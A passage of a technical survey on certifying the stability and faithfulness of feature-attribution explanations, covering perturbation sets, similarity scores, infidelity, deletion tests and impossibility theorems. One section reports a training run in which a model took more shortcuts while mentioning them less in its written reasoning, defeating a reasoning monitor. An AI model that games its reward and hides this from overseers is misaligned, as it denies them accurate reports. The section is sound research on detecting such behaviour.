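For text, the gap between provable and realistic changes is easy to measure. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the nearest word swap. They computed the distance from each of the 30,522 entries in BERT-tiny's vocabulary to its nearest neighbour, using the largest difference in any coordinate. The 3% to 7% is relative to the closest pair, which is 0.030 apart. The median distance is 0.106, so the radius is only 1% to 2% of a typical swap. GPT-2 has different embeddings, so these figures are a rough guide to the results on that model.

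*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) includes a similar check for a toy text classifier. The check uses a radius of 0.0001, which is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. The paper also notes that a word swap changes one position in the text, while the ball allows every position to change at once. A ball large enough to reach the nearest word would therefore also contain a vast number of points that match no sentence.

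A perturbation set can instead consist of actual sentences. *S-GBT* (2026) allows each word to be replaced by any of its nearest neighbours in embedding space. With eight alternatives per word, a 20-word sentence has 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, variants, so a verifier still needs bounds to cover them all. *ProCerDCL* (2026) replaces each word at random, with probability p, by one of its ten nearest neighbours. This p is easy to interpret, since 0.05 means one word in twenty on average. Neighbours are not always synonyms, because words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", often appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings.

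*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) handles this with two lists of edits for each text, one of harmless edits, such as synonyms and typos, and one of edits that change the meaning, such as a negation or a different quantity. The method measures the farthest that any harmless edit moves the text's embedding and the least that any meaning-changing edit moves it. If these distances are 0.2 and 0.5, a ball of radius 0.3 around the original embedding contains every harmless edit on the list and none of the meaning-changing ones. If they were 0.5 and 0.2, no ball around that embedding would separate the two lists. The paper uses this gap to certify decisions about whether texts are similar, but the same measurement could set the radius for an explanation certificate.

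### Large changes in few directions

A realistic change can be large and still be easy to verify. The region that Zhang and colleagues built from five paraphrases was up to 3,500 times as wide as their ball, yet they could still certify some attention patterns over it. The region has only five directions, while the ball has one for every number in every embedding.

A simpler change is brightening a picture, which adds the same amount b to every pixel. If b is added to both inputs of the two-feature network at (0.80, 0.78), the difference x1 − x2 stays at 0.02 and neither ReLU switches. The gradient is therefore (1, 0) for every b between −0.78 and 0.20, which is the whole range that keeps both features between 0 and 1. When the features could vary separately, the same gradient held only for changes below 0.01. To prove the stronger result, a verifier has to treat b as the single input, because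 giving each feature its own range would also allow them to move independently.

A small ball does not cover such changes. Brightening a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.1 moves it a distance of about 390 times the radius that the pixel votes certify.

When an object moves within a picture, a correct map should move with it, but a score that compares the maps pixel by pixel would count this as a large change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) tests whether explanations respond correctly to such transformations. Its scores correlate only weakly with sensitivity to small noise, so the paper recommends measuring both.

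### Restricting the set to realistic data

Rules about the data can exclude impossible inputs. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites several methods that add such rules to formal explanations, including one that extracts them from data. Suppose x1 is an applicant's total number of accounts and x2 the number overdue, on the same scale, so that x2 can never exceed x1. Under this rule alone, the gradient of the two-feature network is (1, 0) for every possible applicant, except when x1 = x2.

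Realistic sets also make it harder to hide bias. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which often run the model on unrealistic inputs. The attackers trained a model that discriminated on real data but was fair on the unrealistic inputs, so its explanations looked fair.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, generate realistic neighbours for tabular data. They divide held-out data into clusters of about ten points and take the most central point of each as its centre. To perturb an input, they move its numerical features towards the centre of a nearby cluster, by default 5% of the way, and occasionally copy a categorical feature from that centre. They discard any neighbour that the model labels differently from the original input. An explanation's robustness is the average rank correlation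 between its map and the maps of about 100 neighbours.

They call a case robust if this average is at least 0.80 and the scores of similar cases also predict a value that high. On Adult, the income dataset, 63% of test cases were robust, 30% were not, and the other 7% passed on their own score but lay in an area where most explanations were less stable. These shares depend heavily on how the researchers combined three attribution methods into one map. On a small cancer dataset, 62% of cases were robust with their own combination rule and 100% with a plain average.

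To check whether the scores are informative, Vascotto and colleagues trained three similar networks on each dataset and compared their predictions. On HELOC, the networks disagreed on 44% of the cases with unstable explanations and 18% of the others. But on Adult, scores based on random noise identified the disagreements better than scores based on realistic neighbours (0.83 against 0.70, where 0.5 is chance). Realistic neighbours usually make explanations look more stable, but they don't always make the score more informative.

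*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) learns the distribution of perturbations instead of assuming one, although it deals with predictions, not explanations. In its image experiments, the learned distribution put more of its probability far from the original input.

Sampled neighbours cannot provide a worst-case proof. A verifier needs the set of allowed inputs in mathematical form, such as a box with linear rules. Rules extracted from data may exclude rare but real people, whom the certificate would then not cover. Before relying on such a set, its designers could check how many new, real cases fall inside it.

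### Changes to data and weights

Real updates give a natural scale for changes to the model. The certificates for counterfactuals allowed weight changes of 0.005 to 0.1, while retraining from a new random start moved some weights by more than 0.6. For changes to the training data, the radius can be the number of examples added, removed or altered, which is easier to interpret. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses an exact solver to certify models against altered training data, and notes that faster, approximate verification often gives vacuous guarantees even when the model is robust.

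### Scores that compare two maps

The choice of score determines which changes in an explanation count as large. Let a and b be two attribution maps with d features each. Researchers commonly compare them in four ways:

- The mean squared error is the average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)² over the features.
- The cosine similarity is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖).
- The top-k overlap is the share of a's k highest-scoring features that are also among b's k highest.
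- The rank correlation compares the order of all the features. Spearman's version is 1 − 6ΣDᵢ² / (d(d² − 1)), where Dᵢ is the change in the rank of feature i and no scores are tied.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists more than a dozen such measures. The two-feature network shows how much they can differ. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, x1 remains the larger feature in 55.6% of noisy copies of (0.80, 0.78), so the smoothed gradient is (0.556, 0.444). Swapping the inputs changes it to (0.444, 0.556). The table compares this change with the change in the ordinary gradient and with two made-up examples.

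| Change in the map | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity | Top-1 overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: (1, 0) to (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Smoothed gradient: (0.556, 0.444) to (0.444, 0.556) | 0.013 | 0.975 | 0 | −1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) to (0.55, 0.45) | 0.12 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) to (0.09, 0.01) | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smoothed map hardly changes by cosine similarity when the inputs swap, but someone who reads only the most important feature would conclude that it changed a lot. In the third row, the top feature stays the same but loses most of its lead. In the last row, the map shrinks to a tenth of its size, and only the mean squared error reflects this.

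Each score therefore supports a different claim about the explanation. Bounding the mean squared error limits how much the attributions change, but only on average. On an MNIST image with 784 pixels, an error of 0.01 would allow one pixel's attribution to change by 2.8 if the others stayed fixed. Cosine similarity measures how well the proportions between attributions are preserved. Top-k overlap measures how many of the k most important features stay the same, and rank correlation measures how well the order of the whole list is preserved.

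A cosine certificate can also protect the top feature if it is strict enough. If the map is scaled to length 1 and g is the gap between its two highest scores, the nearest map in which those scores tie has a cosine similarity of √(1 − g²/2) with the original. The certificate must guarantee a similarity above this threshold. For the smoothed gradient, g is 0.158 and the threshold is 0.994.

Rank correlation has the opposite weakness in long maps, where most features hardly matter. Suppose a map has 100 features and the top ten swap ranks with the next ten. The top-10 overlap is 0, but the rank correlation is 0.988. If instead the top ten keep their ranks and the other 90 are shuffled at random, the overlap is 1 and the rank correlation averages about 0.27.

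These differences also occur in real comparisons. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compares explanations for models of several courses and finds very different patterns depending on whether it uses the overlap of the top ten features or Spearman's correlation. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), which studies explanations from different models that perform about equally well, advises against relying only on Euclidean distance or only on measures of disagreement between top features.

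The sign of a feature's score can matter more than its rank, for example when a loan applicant wants to know whether income counted for or against them. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) therefore measures how many of the top features stay in the top k and keep their sign when the model changes. A stricter version is 1 if the two sets of top features and all their signs match, and 0 otherwise.

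Maps often need scaling before they can be compared, and the choice of scaling also affects which claim a score supports. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes scaling a map's values to sum to 1, which hides any change in their overall size. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) rejects cosine similarity for high-dimensional maps because random high-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular. This may be a better reason to report the chance level than to drop the score. Chance is near 0 for signed maps, but about 0.64 for two unrelated maps of absolute values if the original values are normally distributed.

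### The largest change within a radius

The four scores compare two maps, while a certificate has to cover a whole perturbation set. If φ(x) is the map at x, its maximum sensitivity is the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y within a distance r of x. An upper bound on it guarantees that no permitted input changes the map by more than that bound. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over the same inputs, excluding y = x. An upper bound on it guarantees that the map changes at most in proportion to the input.

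At (0.80, 0.78), the gradient changes by √2, or about 1.41, when the input crosses the kink 0.0141 away, so the Lipschitz estimate is 100. The estimate grows without bound as the point moves closer to the kink, even though the gradient still changes by only 1.41. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 reduces the estimate to about 5.6.

Smoothing also lowers sensitivity in practice. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports an average maximum sensitivity on images of 1.45 for the plain gradient, 1.20 for integrated gradients, and about 0.73 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

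Such measurements usually come from random samples. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, take the largest change among 20 random perturbations of each input, which can only underestimate the true maximum. If each feature of the two-feature example moves at random by up to 0.012, only 1.4% of the resulting points lie across the kink. All 20 samples therefore miss that region about three times in four, giving a sensitivity of 0 instead of 1.41. One of the datasets in that study has 1,776 features, so there is a much larger space in which to miss the worst point. Bound propagation can only overestimate the maximum, so reporting both figures would give a range that contains it.

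### Whether any score matches human judgement

A score of 0.975 is reassuring only if people would also see the two explanations as the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which compares maps by rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity, notes that researchers were still working out how to quantify human visual perception. One of the visual measures, SSIM, came from research on how people judge the quality of distorted photographs, a different task from deciding whether two heatmaps support the same conclusion. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) uses top-k accuracy on the plausible assumption that people tend to care only about the highest-scoring features.

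The nearest direct evidence comes from *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), a study in which people rated counterfactual explanations from three datasets. Standard metrics failed to reflect key aspects of quality as the participants saw it. Because the participants rated the quality of explanations rather than the similarity between them, the study is only a warning against assuming that a similarity score matches human judgement.

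A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show people two maps for the same decision, ask what each suggests about the model, and check which score best predicts whether the answers agree. The experiment would also provide score thresholds. Vascotto and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.80 from the distribution of scores in their data, and nothing yet connects that number to differences a reader would notice.

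### What to report with a certificate

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist for attribution studies that includes the model output being explained, the reference input, the random seeds, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. A certified result should also be reported with the share of cases certified, the radius, the size of the explanation, the abstentions, the computation used, and a check that the guarantee is not vacuous.

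The share of inputs certified should be reported together with the radius, preferably as a curve of one against the other. *AdaptDel* (2025), which certifies predictions on sequences such as texts, warns that a single number does not show how robustness changes with the radius. Its method raised the average radius by over 50%, but the median number of sequences inside the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The number of test cases also matters, because a small sample leaves the share uncertain. Zhang and colleagues certified GPT-2's next word for 20 of 50 inputs, or 40%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 55%.

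An abstention should not count as a failure of the explanation. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the same method certified the top target of attention in 41% of cases at a radius of 0.0005, and attacks changed it in 9%, so half of the cases were undecided. Each input took about 45 minutes, so a larger test would have been slow. Reporting proved, refuted and undecided cases separately would keep readers from mistaking a weak verifier for a fragile model.

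The size of the explanation matters because a large one can pass easily, and the set of all input features always passes. For explanations from a deletion algorithm, the report should also give the number of features with a counterexample, as De Palma and Urban do.

A simple check for vacuity is to run the same procedure on a case where the certificate should mean nothing. *ProCerDCL* was designed to certify that compiling a network, which translates it into faster code, does not change its predictions. When the researchers applied it to the uncompiled network, they got practically the same certified radii as for the compiled one, with a correlation of 1.00. At least 95% of the label changes it counted also occurred in the uncompiled network. The radius therefore measured the network's own robustness to noise and hardly anything about the compiler.

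For attribution stability, the equivalent control is an attribution map that is the same for every input. Its sensitivity is 0 and it passes at any radius, so a certified method has to be compared with it on a measure other than stability.

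## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Even a stable attribution map must be tested for faithfulness to the model, because attribution methods often contradict one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

We can certify that an attribution map is faithful only after deciding what it is supposed to mean. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that a list of features can mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. Scores can predict how the output responds to each feature, or only rank the features. Terminology also varies: *What Makes a Good Explanation?* notes that different papers can call the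 same property "robustness", "stability" or even "fidelity". Compact proofs avoid the choice of meaning, but they evaluate an explanation of a whole model, not of one decision.

### Five scores on one small network

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and observe the output. Many of them "blank" a feature, replacing its value with a supposedly uninformative one, such as zero. Let φ be an attribution map and R a set of named features. Then x_R is the input with only R kept, and x_−R is the input with R blanked.

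- Infidelity is the average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² over random changes I. The map predicts that the output will fall by φ·I, and the bracket is how far it does fall. Lower is better.
- The sufficiency score is f(x) − f(x_R), the loss when only R remains. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is f(x) − f(x_−R), the loss when R disappears. Higher is better.
- Deletion blanks the features one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and adds up the outputs along the way. Lower is better.
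- Insertion starts from a fully blank input, restores the features in the same order and adds up the outputs. Higher is better.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced infidelity. DeYoung and colleagues proposed the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for text classifiers, and Petsiuk and colleagues proposed deletion and insertion for images. The sufficiency score tests much less than the sufficiency proofs because it tries only one replacement for the missing features, while the proofs cover every permitted replacement.

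The table shows the scores for the two-feature network, max(x1, x2) − 0.5, at (0.80, 0.78), with zero as the blank value. For infidelity, I blank one feature at a time, each equally often.

| Score | Map (1, 0), naming x1 | Map (0, 1), naming x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Sufficiency score | 0 | 0.02 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.02 | 0 |
| Deletion | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Insertion | 0.60 | 0.58 |

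If two features are redundant, either one scores almost perfectly on sufficiency and almost zero on comprehensiveness, because the model can still make its prediction from the other when one is removed. Both scores are correct, since sufficiency measures whether a feature is enough to produce the prediction and comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes without it.

The choice of I largely determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity. If I blanks one feature at a time, the map (0.025, 0) has an infidelity of zero, since blanking x1 lowers the output by 0.02 and blanking x2 doesn't change it. If I blanks both features together, the output falls by 0.80, which the gradient (1, 0) predicts exactly, while the map has an infidelity of 0.61. Yeh and colleagues prove that several established methods are each the best possible for some choice of I. The gradient is best for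 tiny changes to single features, and Shapley values, up to a rescaling by the input, are best for a particular weighting of feature subsets.

A well-matched choice of the perturbation I can still be useful. Yeh and colleagues trained one model to rely on a picture and another to rely on its caption, then asked 16 people to use explanations to identify which half each model relied on. When I was set to remove one half of the image, people shown the explanation with the lowest infidelity answered correctly 88% of the time. With the gradient, its smoothed version and integrated gradients, they were right 47% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Each figure rests on only 32 answers, but the gap is large.

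### Why an unstable explanation is unfaithful somewhere nearby

Yeh and colleagues also connect faithfulness to stability. They define worst-case infidelity as the highest infidelity at any input within a distance r of x. Their theorem gives it a floor:

worst-case infidelity ≥ ((A − B − B′)/2)².

A is the most that a shift of the input within r can change the map's prediction φ·I, averaged over I. B is the most that such a shift can change the model's output at x, and B′ is the same quantity at the altered input x − I. If a shift changes the map's predictions a lot but barely changes the model's outputs, the map must be wrong at the original input or the shifted one.

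If each feature in the two-feature network can move by up to 0.02, the input can cross the kink. The gradient then flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so A is 0.79, while B and B′ are both 0.02. The theorem guarantees that the worst-case infidelity is at least 0.14, and its actual value is 0.32.

The published statement omits a necessary condition, that A is at least B + B′. Otherwise the formula squares a negative number. The function f(x) = x, with its gradient, 1, as the map, is a counterexample. The map is perfect everywhere and A is zero, yet for r = 0.1 the formula gives a lower bound of 0.01. The corrected theorem gives no guarantee for stable maps. It also adds little in practice, because anyone who finds the shift that flips the map can compute the infidelity at both points directly.

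Smoothing often lowers both sensitivity and infidelity. On MNIST, it cut the gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. In the two-feature network, the smoothed gradient (0.54, 0.46) has an infidelity of 0.15, half that of the original gradient. As Yeh and colleagues widened the averaging region, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell only up to a point and then rose.

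### Three criteria, three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four yes-or-no features for which three of the scores each rank a different map first. With all four features present, the output is 20, and removing a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores use each map's top two features.

| Map | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency score (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
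|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first map gives each feature's exact contribution when the other three are present. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so the map ranks last on the other two scores. This disagreement does not come from measurement error, so more data would not resolve it.

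To locate such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria as combinations of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons. They recommend justifying these choices by how the explanation will be used and reporting them with the result. The scheme does not cover criteria that remove features and retrain the model, and some desirable properties are provably incompatible with one another, whatever the explanation is used for.

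A US lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, which divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the input variables. The example in their paper uses a strong reference applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every variable. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference just above the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short.

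Factors that act together are harder to explain. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, correcting it would lower the score by 4, but the applicant would have no reason to check it.

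Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite fault. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice lists neither. The two-feature network behaves similarly. The law doesn't specify which ranking rule to use, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. Their method restricts the choice of reference more than the choice of score.

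### What to put in place of a missing pixel

A deletion test also requires choosing what to put in place of the deleted input. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used deletion to rank more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures with the classifier ResNet-50. They varied only the replacement for the deleted pixels, trying 11 options such as zero, the mean, random noise and a local average. The ranking depended heavily on the replacement, as it also did for a vision transformer.

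Insertion gave steadier rankings, but it starts from an entirely blank image, which is unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how far each intermediate image was from its nearest training example in the network's representation, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. The steadier rankings therefore largely reflect which methods bring the image close to the training data fastest. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, an earlier proposal for stabilizing the ranking, did not remove the dependence either.

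The problem arises even in a linear model. For f = 2·x1 + x2 at (0.2, 0.8), the gradient ranks x1 first. The gradient multiplied by the input gives 0.4 and 0.8, so it ranks x2 first. The table gives the average deletion scores for both orders, where lower is better.

| How deletion alters a feature | x1 first | x2 first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | x2 first |
| Subtracts noise between 0 and 1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | x1 first |
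| Adds noise between 0 and 1 | 4.9 | 4.4 | x2 first |

Picard and colleagues correctly prove that the gradient multiplied by the input is optimal when the blank value is zero. They also state that the plain gradient is optimal when deletion adds noise between 0 and 1, but that proof has a sign error. Such noise raises this model's output on average, so the gradient's order gives the worst possible deletion score, as the last row shows. Their claim about the gradient becomes true if deletion subtracts the noise. Their conclusion that the best method changes with the replacement still holds.

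As a remedy, they propose a separate blank image for each network. An optimizer searches for an image that sets the activations just before the final layer to zero, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of the dataset. For a given distance from the training data, this removed more information than the usual replacements. Filling the deleted region with a generative model works less well. In their example, a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, and when the snow is deleted, the generator puts it back.

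The custom blank image makes sense for comparing methods on one network, but it does not show that the resulting ranking is correct. Scores for two networks with different blank images are not directly comparable.

### Equally accurate models as a consistency check

For their main checks in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) shift a feature by a fixed amount instead of blanking it. They trained 85 models on each of two tabular datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine. They tested SHAP and LIME for five kinds of consistency between the methods' scores and the models' behaviour. The table gives the share of cases that failed.

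| Expected behaviour | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature moves the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Models that share a top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Low-scoring features can shift without consequences | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
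| The top two scores are in proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third row is the most worrying. When the explanations of two equally good models had different top features, the difference usually did not reflect a difference in what the models responded to. Such disagreements were uncommon, though, at 10% to 12% of pairs for SHAP and 3% or fewer for LIME. The top feature under LIME was the same for almost every model, and Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether one feature really dominates or LIME hides the differences between models.

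A failed check doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. In the linear model 2·x1 + x2, suppose both features average zero and an input has x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. SHAP correctly gives x1 no credit because its value is exactly average, yet shifting x1 moves the output twice as much as shifting x2 by the same amount. SHAP measures the effect of a feature's difference from its average, while the test measures how much the output changes when the feature is shifted.

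Spieker and colleagues propose using the checks to choose among accurate models, preferring those whose explanations pass. This is reasonable when several models perform equally well, and it needs no ground truth. But it favours explanations that predict the effect of small shifts, which is only one of the things a reader might take a map to show.

### Explanations that a model writes about itself

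Language models can also explain themselves in words, often by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Such text has no scores to compare with output changes, so researchers instead look for something that demonstrably influenced the answer and check whether the text mentions it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that made a model's written reasoning less faithful. The run penalized shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high grade without doing the task properly, and applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that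 went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

If both measures track the same shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The result depends on a separate shortcut detector, and neither percentage includes shortcuts it missed.

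Attribution maps can have a similar problem when models are trained to make the maps look better. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers on pictures with planted clues, such as a coloured patch that gave away the class. Penalties that pushed the maps towards the real object raised the share of attribution on it by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the clue by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background masked out raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Neither better-looking maps nor more robust models reliably scored higher on faithfulness.

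A tester can give a statistical guarantee for a model's explanation of its own answer by first turning a sentence of the explanation into a testable claim. Suppose the model states that a hint in the prompt did not affect its answer. The tester can remove the hint from 59 randomly chosen prompts where the model makes this claim. If the answer stays the same every time, the claim is false for fewer than 5% of such prompts, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the model answers without randomness. Otherwise, the tester has to allow for answers that change by chance.

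This covers one named hint. The Google run concerned influences that the text left out, and certifying that a text omits nothing important would require a complete list of what could have influenced the answer. A worst-case proof is even further off, because the rigorous attention bounds described earlier apply to only the first layer of GPT-2.

### Which scores a verifier could bound

A few runs of the model give most of these scores exactly for one input and one blank value, so no verifier is needed. A proof becomes useful when the score must hold for a whole range of inputs or blank values.

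| Score | Exact at one input? | Could an existing verifier bound it over a range? |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency score | yes, 2 runs | yes, on networks that the verifier can handle |
| Comprehensiveness | yes, 2 runs | only from above |
| Deletion and insertion | yes, 1 run per feature | yes for a fixed ranking, but loosely |
| Infidelity, listed changes | yes, 1 run per change | for gradient maps of small networks |
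| Infidelity, continuous random changes | no, only an estimate | not directly |
| Self-written explanations | no, only repeated tests | no, without a formal claim and a far stronger verifier |

The sufficiency score is the easiest to certify, because it depends on the lowest output when R stays fixed and the other features vary. In the two-feature network, the earlier proof that x1 is sufficient also shows that x1's sufficiency score is at most 0 for every blank value.

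For comprehensiveness, a guaranteed minimum loss is vacuous whenever the permitted blank values include the original one, because replacing a value with itself causes no loss. A verifier can instead prove a maximum loss. In the two-feature network, for example, blanking x1 provably causes a loss of at most 0.02, whatever value replaces it. Evidence that a feature matters has to come from counterexamples, which the deletion algorithm already finds.

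Deletion and insertion need a separate bound for each step, so an MNIST image needs 784. The sum of these bounds is loose because the worst blank value may differ from step to step. If the input also varies, the ranking can change, and the pixel votes certify only which pixels are near the top, not their order.

The gradient ranges of Wicker and colleagues can give an upper bound on infidelity. The difference between the outputs at x and x − I is the average gradient along the line between them, multiplied by I. If each partial derivative varies by at most δᵢ over a box that contains this line, the gradient map's prediction is off by at most Σ|Iᵢ|δᵢ. But blanking a feature is a large change, so the box must be large. In the two-feature example, the bound is 0.62 and the infidelity is 0.304. Yeh and colleagues derive a similar bound from a limit on second derivatives, but ReLU networks have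 no such limit. If the random changes are continuous, the verifier would also have to find the worst case of an average, whereas verification queries usually concern one input at a time.

A lender that uses ten factors can run the model on all 1,024 mixtures of the applicant's values and the reference's, which gives any of the blanking scores exactly. A verifier would help if the reference were a range of applicants just above the approval threshold instead of one profile, because it could show whether the stated reasons stay the same for every reference in that range.

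## Guarantees that cannot be had

Faster verifiers and tighter bounds would improve many certificates for explanations, but some guarantees would remain impossible to obtain. An attribution map may discard information needed for the guarantee, two desirable properties may contradict each other, or the computation may take too long to be feasible. Each of these limits depends on assumptions, and a weaker guarantee is usually still possible.

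### Two models with the same attribution

People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature does not matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither reading is safe for a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods have two properties:

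- They are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output at x minus its average output over some reference inputs.
- They are linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

In a model with one feature, completeness alone determines the score. Suppose the feature is income on a scale from 0 to 1, the applicant's income is 0.5, and the reference income is 0.

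| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Score | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | output rises |
| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.25) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | output falls |
| max(x, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | output rises |

The first two models have the same score, but more income helps in one and hurts in the other. The first and third give the same output for every income above 0.4, yet their scores differ by a factor of five.

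The general proof works the same way. It starts with a model that depends on only one feature and has any chosen behaviour within a distance δ of that feature's current value. By linearity and completeness, the feature's score is the output at x minus the average reference output. Changing the function outside the interval can change that average without affecting the behaviour inside, so the score can take any value. This requires some reference inputs to lie outside the interval, and the model class must contain the changed functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

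Suppose a rule uses the scores to decide whether a feature raises or lowers a model's output. If the rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model in which the feature raises the output, then for some model in which the feature lowers it, the rule is right at most 10% of the time. Randomly guessing "raises" 90% of the time, without looking at the model, does just as well.

The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores revealed which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, its smoothed version and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method beat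 guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about scores for whole regions.

The distance between the reference and the input also matters. Consider the models ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the reference inputs have mean 0 and their squares have a mean between 0.5 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for about 30% of the models. With a single reference value of 0.8, the signs differ for only 2%. Bilodeau and colleagues put the share above 25% in both cases because their statement omits a condition on the average reference input.

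The theorem does not rule out relying on the gradient for small enough changes, since the gradient is the slope at that point. For larger changes, the user can run the model on the changed inputs. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. When only a few features vary, a verifier can often prove the answer by bounding the output over their ranges.

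### Rankings when equally good models disagree

Suppose x1 and x2 are almost equal for every applicant, like income before and after a small deduction. The models 2·x1 + x2 and x1 + 2·x2 then make nearly the same predictions but rank the features in opposite orders. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine whether one ranking can serve all such models. They want it to have three properties, given here in a slightly weaker form:

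- Faithful: it never places a feature above one that the model scores higher.
- Stable: it is the same for every equally good model.
- Complete: it decides the order of every pair. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

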